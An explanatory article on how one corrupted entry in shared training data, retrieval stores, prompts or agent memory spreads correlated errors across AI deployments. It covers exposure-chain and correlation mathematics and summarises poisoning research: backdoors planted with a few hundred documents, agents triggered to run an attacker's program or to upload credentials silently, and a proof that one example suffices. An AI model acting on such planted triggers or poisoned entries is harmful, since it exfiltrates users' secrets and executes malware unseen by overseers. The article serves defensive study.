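# How one corrupted reference entry spreads errors across a fleet of AI deployments

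## How many AI deployments come to depend on the same entry

Companies usually run many AI assistants on one trained model, connect them to one collection of company documents and, increasingly, let them share notes from past tasks. This saves work and keeps answers consistent, but a single wrong item in the shared material can produce the same wrong answer in many places at once. People who notice the error may look for its cause in the wrong place.

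*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses three AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, to prepare financial reports for its board. One agent pulls customer records, another summarises regulatory trends and the third writes the reports. Someone uploads a document to the knowledge store that all three share. It is formatted like a genuine compliance policy under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting, but following it puts raw customer identifiers into board reports, against the company's own rules and European privacy law. In every reporting cycle, all three agents retrieve the document, cite it as authority and include the identifiers. Three months after the upload, the compliance team notices, suspects the model and has it retrained. The violation stops,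 then returns one cycle later because the document is still in the store. Comparing the agents with one another would not have helped, because their agreement looks like independent confirmation even though all three rely on the same document.

The three agents form a small *fleet*, meaning all the deployments that share a model, knowledge base, memory store or training signal. Each deployment, such as one customer's assistant or one agent, is a *site*. A *reference entry* is one item that a system learns from or consults, such as a training example, document or memory record. The uploaded policy is a *corrupted entry*, meaning one that is false, harmful, outdated or applied outside the conditions in which it held. Errors from such an entry are a *correlated failure* because they occur together at different sites more often than independent errors would.

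Vendors now sell shared knowledge bases as a feature. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ* (2026) announces a product that lets many agents draw on the same knowledge base, aimed at developers of "agent fleets" under the motto "Build once, reuse everywhere." The product also works with other companies' assistants, including Claude and ChatGPT, so deployments that run different models can still depend on one document. Microsoft also describes teams that start new agents on an existing knowledge base so they don't have to rebuild data connections and access rules for each project.

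### Training examples and reward signals

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Every site that uses the model uses the same weights, so any effect a training example had on them is present at every site. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates the models in ChatGPT by taking a base model that has already gone through general training, fine-tuning it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning. Corrupted entries can enter at each stage. The US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists text scraped from the web, instruction-tuning examples and human feedback for reinforcement learning as places where an attacker may plant data.

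A *reward signal* is a score for a model's response. During reinforcement learning the model receives a prompt and writes several responses, the signal rates them, and the training software changes the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In the simplest textbook version of this step, the weights θ change in proportion to

(r − b) ∇θ log pθ(y | x)

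where x is the prompt, y the response, pθ(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to that response, r the score and b the average score. The gradient ∇θ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. A response with an above-average score moves them that way, and one with a below-average score moves them the opposite way. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the score was deserved. If raters approve a flattering but false answer, such answers become more likely, and since the same weights serve every prompt, the change can extend to questions that nobody rated. One mistaken rating is usually a small term among very many. A fault in the signal itself is more serious, because it affects every response that the signal scores. OpenAI combines several signals, among them correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting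 can be wrong even where each signal is useful.

### Retrieval documents

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) leaves the weights alone and changes what the model reads. Software first splits each document in the knowledge base into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) puts it, approximately captures the meaning of the text. When a user asks a question, the software embeds the question as well and compares the result with the stored passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

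s(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is close to 1 when question q and passage d point in nearly the same direction. The search returns the k passages with the highest scores, the software puts them into the prompt next to the question, and the language model writes its answer from both.

A document's influence in this procedure depends on its rank, and the size of the store offers little protection. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) retrieved five documents per question (k = 5) from a store of 182,546. One document is about 0.0005% of that store, but it makes up a fifth of the retrieved material if it ranks in the top five for a question. It normally has no effect on unrelated questions.

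Models can follow retrieved text very closely. In the same benchmark, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 42.3% of exam questions correctly without documents, 98.6% with accurate documents and 27% with factually wrong ones. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The 27% figure overstates the effect one bad entry would have in an ordinary store, because Yang and colleagues derived the documents from the exam questions and a filter kept every accurate document out of the search results. Even so, the wrong documents caused the model to miss some questions it had answered correctly without them.

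A corrupted entry can do less harm when the model also sees a correct document. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) placed a false sales report beside the true one on a shared company drive and asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant about the sales. Copilot presented both reports with links, so a careful reader would have seen the conflict. The false report displaced the true one only after the researchers added text to it that addressed the assistant directly. A corrupted entry in the store therefore spreads an error only if the search returns it, the model adopts it, and the checks miss the result.

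### Shared prompts and agent memory

Many applications place a *system prompt*, a block of instructions from the developer, ahead of whatever the user types. Developers often include worked examples in it, which are sample questions with the kind of answer they want the model to imitate. A faulty worked example reaches the model without a search because it is in the prompt on every call at every site that uses that prompt, even when it is irrelevant to the call.

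*Agent memory* consists of records that an agent writes during one task and retrieves in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the persistent store, W is a write function that turns the agent's current context into an update of the store, and R is a retrieval function that maps a query to some of the stored entries. The agent's context disappears when a session ends, but the record that W saved remains in S. When R retrieves that record in a later session, the agent treats it as trusted background. The record may be a fact, an account of a past action and its outcome, or a procedure. Errors in procedures have the most direct effect because the agent carries out the steps.

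Dash and colleagues distinguish four occasions for a write:

- an input explicitly instructs the agent to remember something;
- the system prompt contains a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant;
- the software condenses the conversation because the session is ending or the context is full;
- the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

An explicit instruction settles what the record will contain. Otherwise, the model's judgement shapes it, and even accurate inputs can produce a wrong record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an authorised summariser that turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. A single write can affect later sessions, because they can retrieve the record without further action by the person or program that caused it.

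Dash and colleagues exclude stores that several users share, so their study is more about one agent over time than about a fleet. Commercial products do allow sharing. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* defines a memory store as a collection of text documents, which the agent reads and writes as ordinary files across sessions. Anthropic suggests attaching one read-only store to many sessions as shared reference material, though read-and-write access is the default. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* mentions a read-only store for a whole organisation, with separate writable stores for individual users. Agents cannot add their own mistakes to a read-only store, but they will all read any mistake its maintainers make. In a writable shared store, one agent's mistaken note becomes a reference entry for the others.

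### How fast an entry acts, how long it lasts and what deletion achieves

| Route | Takes effect | Lasts | Effect of deleting the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or reward example | When sites receive the newly trained model | As long as sites run those weights, and sometimes through later training | None on existing weights |
| Retrieval document | When the search index updates | Until the index drops it | Ends retrieval of the original; documents derived from it remain |
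| Worked example in a shared prompt | On the next call with the new prompt | Until someone edits the prompt | Ends its direct influence on new calls |
| Memory record | In the first later session that retrieves it | Indefinitely, unless the store expires or removes it | Summaries, copies and later procedures may remain |

A ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows roughly how long it takes to change prompts and weights. OpenAI released the new model over a Thursday and Friday, and by Sunday had concluded that its behaviour was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday returning to the previous model. Changing a shared prompt is thus also the quickest way to reduce the effects of a fault in the weights. The return to the old model worked because OpenAI still had one from before the fault, but it also undid the rest of the update.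 A clean earlier model is not always available. OpenAI found the cause of another unwanted habit only after the next model had begun training, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Further training does not reliably remove a fault either. NIST cites attacks in which a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, survived both users' fine-tuning and additional safety training.

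RoyChowdhury and colleagues repeatedly asked Copilot the same question and recorded when the answer changed. With 100 to 500 genuine documents on the topic, false material changed the answer after 74 to 406 seconds, and took longer when there were more documents. After they deleted a false file, it still affected answers for about 42 seconds, because Copilot searches an index that refreshes at intervals. When they removed the false text but kept the file, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. These measurements cover one product in 2024, and an index that refreshes more slowly would take longer both to pick up false material and to drop it.

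The delay after deletion matters less than what people did before it. An employee who receives a wrong sales figure from the assistant may write it into a plan and save the plan on the same drive. The assistant can then retrieve the plan even after someone deletes the original report. The problem is worse for memory, because agents and their software routinely produce derived records. Lin and colleagues note that deleting the visible entry can leave its content in summaries, search indexes and copies. They also report a study in which agents distilled new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it, and required perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which.

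Each route therefore needs its own remedy, but a wrong answer does not show which route produced it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that operators may retrain a model when they should quarantine its memory. The company in the opening case similarly retrained its model when it should have corrected a document, and further retraining would not have fixed the error.

### Planted entries, honest errors and copies

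*Poisoning* means deliberately planting a corrupted entry. NIST applies the term data poisoning only to training data, while researchers such as Dash and colleagues also write of memory poisoning. The wider sense suits a fleet better because a planted document can do as much damage as a planted training example. Many entries become corrupted without an attacker. Yang and colleagues list data-entry mistakes, conflicts between document versions, scanning errors and old text that nobody removed. Other examples are an outdated price list and a workaround that an agent recorded for one customer and later applies to another.

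Once a model relies on an entry, the author's intention doesn't affect the answer, but it greatly affects which defences work. An attacker can word an entry so that searches find it and filters miss it, while an honest error may sit unread for years. However, honest errors can get past defences that stop attackers. A rule that only authorised staff may write to the store stops many attackers, but it doesn't stop an authorised employee from uploading the wrong version. Similarly, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't catch an outdated price list.

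How an entry spreads also affects how many deployments it reaches and how easily it can be removed. In the opening case, many sites read one stored document, so only readers of that store are affected, and removing the document stops new errors at their source. Agents can also copy an entry to each other in messages or shared files. Each recipient then has its own version and may pass it on, so the number of affected agents can grow with every exchange, and deleting the original leaves the other versions in place. Both can happen at once in a writable shared store, where many agents read the entry and some write it back in new words.

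## Mathematical models of correlated error

A corrupted entry can do harm only when a query is relevant to it, and retrieval, adoption and a missed check must follow. These steps form the *exposure chain*. Multiplying their probabilities gives the share of all queries that end in an uncaught error:

h = P(relevant) × P(retrieved | relevant) × P(adopted | retrieved) × P(uncaught | adopted)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each later factor counts only the queries that passed the step before it.

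Suppose that 1,000 sites share a knowledge base in which an outdated document gives the wrong deadline for a tax filing. The deadline comes up in 2% of queries. The search returns the document for 90% of those queries, the model repeats the old date 70% of the time, and reviewers miss 80% of the wrong answers. About 1% of all queries (0.02 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) therefore result in a wrong deadline being given out. If each site answers 100 queries a day, that is about 1,000 wrong deadlines daily across the fleet. The entry's *reach*, the share of tasks whose output it changes, is about 1.3%, because it includes the wrong answers that reviewers catch.

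Halving any one factor halves the harm, so an operator can work on whichever is easiest to change. The route an error takes fixes some factors. The retrieval factor, for instance, is always 1 for a worked example in a shared prompt. An attacker can raise several factors at once by wording a document carefully.

### How many sites fail at once

The chain gives an average. It does not show whether the errors come one at a time or all together, which depends on the correlation between sites. If K is the number of sites that fail on a given day, its variance is

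Var(K) = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

Here N is the number of sites and p is the probability that any one of them fails that day. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single site's outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The correlation ρ, averaged over all pairs of sites, is 0 if sites fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. It is counted N − 1 times because each site can fail together with each of the N − 1 others.

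With N = 1,000 sites and a daily failure probability of p = 0.01 for each, an average of 10 sites fail per day whatever the correlation ρ. The standard deviation is about 3 at ρ = 0 and about 70 at ρ = 0.5.

The tax document can produce either pattern. Suppose each site handles one query a day. If questions about the deadline reach the sites independently, about 10 sites give a wrong date on a typical day. If instead every site gets the question on the same day, once every fifty days, about 500 sites give the wrong date that day and none do on the other 49. The average is still 10 a day, but ρ is now about 0.5. An operator who watches only the average error rate can't tell these cases apart, and a spot check on a day when the question isn't asked would find no errors.

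Even a small average correlation matters in a large fleet. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 sites read the bad document, that their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and that all other pairs are independent. The average correlation over all pairs is then only 0.005, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to almost 8.

A larger fleet does not average the problem away. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study AI trading agents and write the variance of the agents' average behaviour as

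(1 − ρ) σ² / N + ρ σ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour. The part divided by N shrinks as agents join, but ρσ² stays the same. Setting σ² = p(1 − p) and multiplying by N², which turns an average into a count, gives the formula for failing sites. Both formulas describe sites that share a cause. Where agents copy the entry to one another, the spread depends instead on the reproduction number R, the average number of further agents that each affected agent reaches.

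### What correlation does to voting

A common safeguard is to ask several models and take the majority answer. If three models each err 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If all three models make the same errors because they read the same document, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the two extra models add nothing. If only half of each model's errors come from a shared entry that misleads all three at once, the vote still fails about 2.7% of the time, and nearly all of those failures come from the shared entry.

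*The Universe of Universes* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of models,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) ρ)

The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be as reliable as the average of N correlated ones. Ten models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent models, and adding more models cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

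Software engineers encountered correlated errors decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification for a missile-launch decision to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. They then ran each of the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

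Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to passages of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. The specification acted as a shared reference entry, and changing the agent, the model or the programming language did not remove its weaknesses. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups had no failures.

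*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared voting among programs from one model with voting among programs from different models, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Votes of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. With five programs, the share of fully correct results rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

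### Can a more accurate shared algorithm make decisions worse?

In the models so far, sharing changes how widely errors vary but not their average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing can also worsen the average. They use *algorithmic monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The result rests on two conditions:

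- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate in first place on either list is still better, on average, than the one in second place on that list. The firm that hires second therefore gains more from a fresh ranking than from the next name on the list its rival used.
- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

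Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluators. This advantage shrinks as the algorithm improves, until the firm does equally well with either. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would have with its own evaluators against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, each would have done better if both had used evaluators. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, each firm does best by using it whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than they would have with human evaluators.

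The effect is often small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct cases in which the total turns from positive to negative, because a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces. The conditions do not always hold, and in Plackett-Luce, a standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With some kinds of random error and 15 candidates, a firm can gain by using its rival's ranking.

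Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later concluded, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. One common objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one under any system, and a candidate whom one firm passes over may be next on the list for another. Critics also worry that applicants will learn to game a single algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that when firms use different algorithms, applicants can still pick one firm and game its algorithm, and that averaging several algorithms into one makes gaming harder.

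They take the objection about lost information more seriously, but they give three reasons to discount it:

- The models assume that separate decision-makers err independently, although people share biases and algorithms share training data.
- Firms can look for information that the shared algorithm lacks. In a related model where firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach.
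- One algorithm can combine the information that many separate ones would have used. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' independent estimates led to better hires than separate rankings did. An ordinary shared ranking, based on a single estimate, did worst.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and likewise concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

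### From a shared model to a shared entry

Much of this debate depends on the fact that only one firm can hire a given person. Most AI deployments have no such constraint, since one assistant's correct answer doesn't prevent another from giving the same answer. The loss Kleinberg and Raghavan describe therefore doesn't arise when sites simply look up a fact. Sharing a document lowers the average number of errors if it is more accurate than the documents each site would otherwise keep.

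The defence against the exclusion objection does not apply here either. A fixed number of jobs limits how many people a bad hiring algorithm can shut out, but nothing similar limits how many patients can receive the same wrong dose from a shared guideline. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their analysis mainly covers exclusive opportunities, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

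Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exploration applies well to AI deployments, especially to agent memory. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one that looks better so far. If everyone shares the same records, a run of bad luck can make the whole group permanently abandon the better option. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to make this mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that the difference persists over long periods. Agents that share a note wrongly saying a tool doesn't work are in the same position, since none of them will try the tool again and discover the error. Occasional random trials reduce the problem.

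Hedden and Raghavan observe that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when all outcomes depend on one algorithm. Similarly, one shared document is easier to correct than a thousand local copies.

Repeating a question does not help if the error comes from the shared material. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors caused by the training data from errors caused by randomness in the training procedure. If a single model has probability q of misjudging a case, then k models trained on k independent datasets all misjudge it with probability q^k. For q = 0.05 and k = 3, that is 1 in 8,000. Retraining on the same data gives a comparable improvement only when the errors come from randomness in training. If the data contain no example of a rare group, every model trained on them may misjudge the same members of that group. Similarly, asking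 an assistant three times with the same false document in its prompt can correct a chance misreading but not an error in the document.

### Do models from different providers err together?

Buying models from several companies may reduce correlation less than operators hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models err independently, because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against common benchmarks. Measurements mostly support the warning.

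Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between market price and true value. The remaining behaviour was similar across models. Averaging it over any number of models could not reduce its variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would provide, because all the pairs come from the same seven models. The remaining behaviour is not all error, since it includes reasonable responses to trends and analysts' views.

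*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on estimation puzzles, errors correlated at 0.906 between repeated answers from one small model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.591, 30 models are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Using different models thus reduced the correlation, but choosing them from different families brought no clear further reduction.

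Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of correlated failure than the provider's name. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together. If the answers share patterns, the combined compressed file is only slightly larger than the file for one answer alone. They corrected for how often each character occurs. For all 703 pairs of models, they then measured how much more often than chance would predict both models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

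Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures. After adjustment for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess shared failure fell from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most diverse. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the excess but would not eliminate it. Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups of models chosen this way make better joint decisions.

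The highest reported error correlation, an average of 0.77, overstates how much models' own mistakes coincide. Spiro (2026) measured it in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction platform Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts close to 50% would produce strongly correlated errors. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.77 makes three models worth 1.18 independent ones by the usual formula, rather than the 1.3 that Spiro gives.

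Spiro also examined whether the models' biases had passed to people. He compared human forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's launch on 179 questions that were open in both periods. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the true outcomes. After he accounted for the movement towards the outcomes, the remaining pull towards the models was 0.023 and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it does not rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their joint forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. People who rely on an assistant for routine work may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

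### How much protection a mix of providers offers

A mix of models helps most when the fault lies in one provider's model. If a fleet divides its sites equally among three unrelated models, a bad training example in one of them directly affects at most a third of the sites. The protection is weaker if the models share training text or a base model. When the models vote on an answer, the programming experiments suggest that a mix achieves a little under half the benefit of true independence.

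A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing models for both their accuracy and the new information each adds to the group.

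A mix offers much less protection against a corrupted document that every model reads. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of the agents' remaining behaviour into a part shared within a model family (σa²), a part shared by all agents because of their common surroundings (σp²) and a part specific to each agent (σe²). The correlation between agents from different families is then

ρ = σp² / (σa² + σp² + σe²)

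Mixing model families removes σa² from the numerator but leaves σp², the term a shared document affects. If the three variance components are equal, errors correlate at 0.67 between agents of the same family and at 0.33 between agents of different families. If a false document quadruples σp², these correlations rise to 0.83 and 0.67, so the mixed fleet becomes as correlated as the single-family fleet was before.

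The same researchers simulated markets in which every AI agent read the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as they did with only random traders. Under neutral commentary, all of the agents' orders moved the price in the right direction. Under the false commentary, only 68% did for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment did not directly test a mix of models, but the commentary misled models from both Google and Anthropic.

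In the exposure chain, a mix of models mainly changes the adoption factor. Suppose the operator of the tax assistants divides the sites equally among three models that repeat the old deadline 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. On the day every site gets the question, about 360 sites give the wrong date, down from 500. Correcting the document would reduce that number to zero. Letting some sites check the date against an independently maintained source would protect those sites even before anyone noticed the error.

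## Experiments on training data and reward examples

Because every site runs the same weights, the risk from corrupted training examples depends on how many it takes to change those weights noticeably.

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on more text. To poison 0.1% of the data for a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

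### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and trained every combination three times.

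Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the *perplexity* (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

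The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor from a similar number of poisoned documents.

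The same pattern appeared in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers then taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch by fine-tuning it on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. They fitted the results with the formula

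success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the data similarly well. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

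The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, so the claim that 250 documents would suffice for much larger models is an extrapolation. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and it may not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a simulation of such training, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who is unaware of a fault may have no examples that address it.

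### From gibberish to harmful actions

More recent work has tested backdoors that trigger harmful actions, and has included realistic later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to create a backdoor that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request included a file path containing the word "anthropic".

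The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. This measure overstates the risk in a single attempt, but it suits a fleet, where the same trigger may come up many times. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a trigger made of rare characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of outputs, and they scored about the same as clean models on standard tests.

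At 0.1%, the poison amounts to 100 million tokens, far more than in the gibberish experiments. The attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The rise with model size suggests larger models may be more vulnerable, but the evidence comes from three small models.

The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change that mentioned the malicious command as a routine installation step. Transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger were usually less effective. A model can therefore act on a false statement in its training text. Honest mistakes in technical documentation could conceivably have the same effect, but they rarely appear in as many different wordings as the poisoned documents, which Hu and colleagues generated from 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles.

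Complex behaviour may also require more examples during fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 4 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026, without mentioning the upload in its reply. It covered 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up almost half the data. Success was common from about 1,000 examples. For the language switch, 50 to 90 examples were enough, but with a different model and training method, so complexity may not explain the whole gap.

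Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same data mix ended with almost identical training loss, the error that training minimises, but their backdoors fired on 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests. A developer watching the training loss would have no warning. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would make the fault easier to notice.

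Simpler faults need far fewer examples and no special trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The poisoned examples were answers to one kind of creative task, such as writing a poem from a title, and each mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a particular country. Training repeated each poisoned example up to six times. Under the most effective of 16 poisoning designs, 11 of the 12 models included the chosen content in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all designs was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of outputs. In a fleet, such a fault would almost never show up at sites that don't handle the affected task.

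### A proof that one example can be enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in some simple models with a single poisoned training example. The attacker does not need to see the other training examples and needs to know only general facts about the data and the training method.

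Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which represents each input as a list of numbers x and labels it +1 if f · x is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Training chooses the weights f that minimise

½|f|² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f · x)

The first term keeps the weights small. The second adds a penalty for each training example whose score has the wrong sign for its label y, or has the right sign but is less than 1 from zero. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. At the minimum, f equals C times the sum of yx over the penalised examples, plus partial contributions from examples exactly at the margin. A long vector x therefore affects the weights more than a short one.

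The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example xₚ in that direction, with length r and label +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to most others. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between xₚ and each of the n clean examples is therefore no larger in size than some small number τ. Let R be the length of the longest clean example. If the poisoned example still had a score below 1 after training, it would add Cr² to its own score, while the clean examples together could subtract at most CnτRr. The score would then be at least Cr² − CnτRr. If that quantity exceeds 1, the assumption contradicts itself, so the score must be at least 1. This is the case whenever

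r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds B times xₚ to any input, where B is the largest absolute score that the classifier gives a clean input. This raises the score by at least B, so even an input that scored −B now scores at least 0 and receives the label +1.

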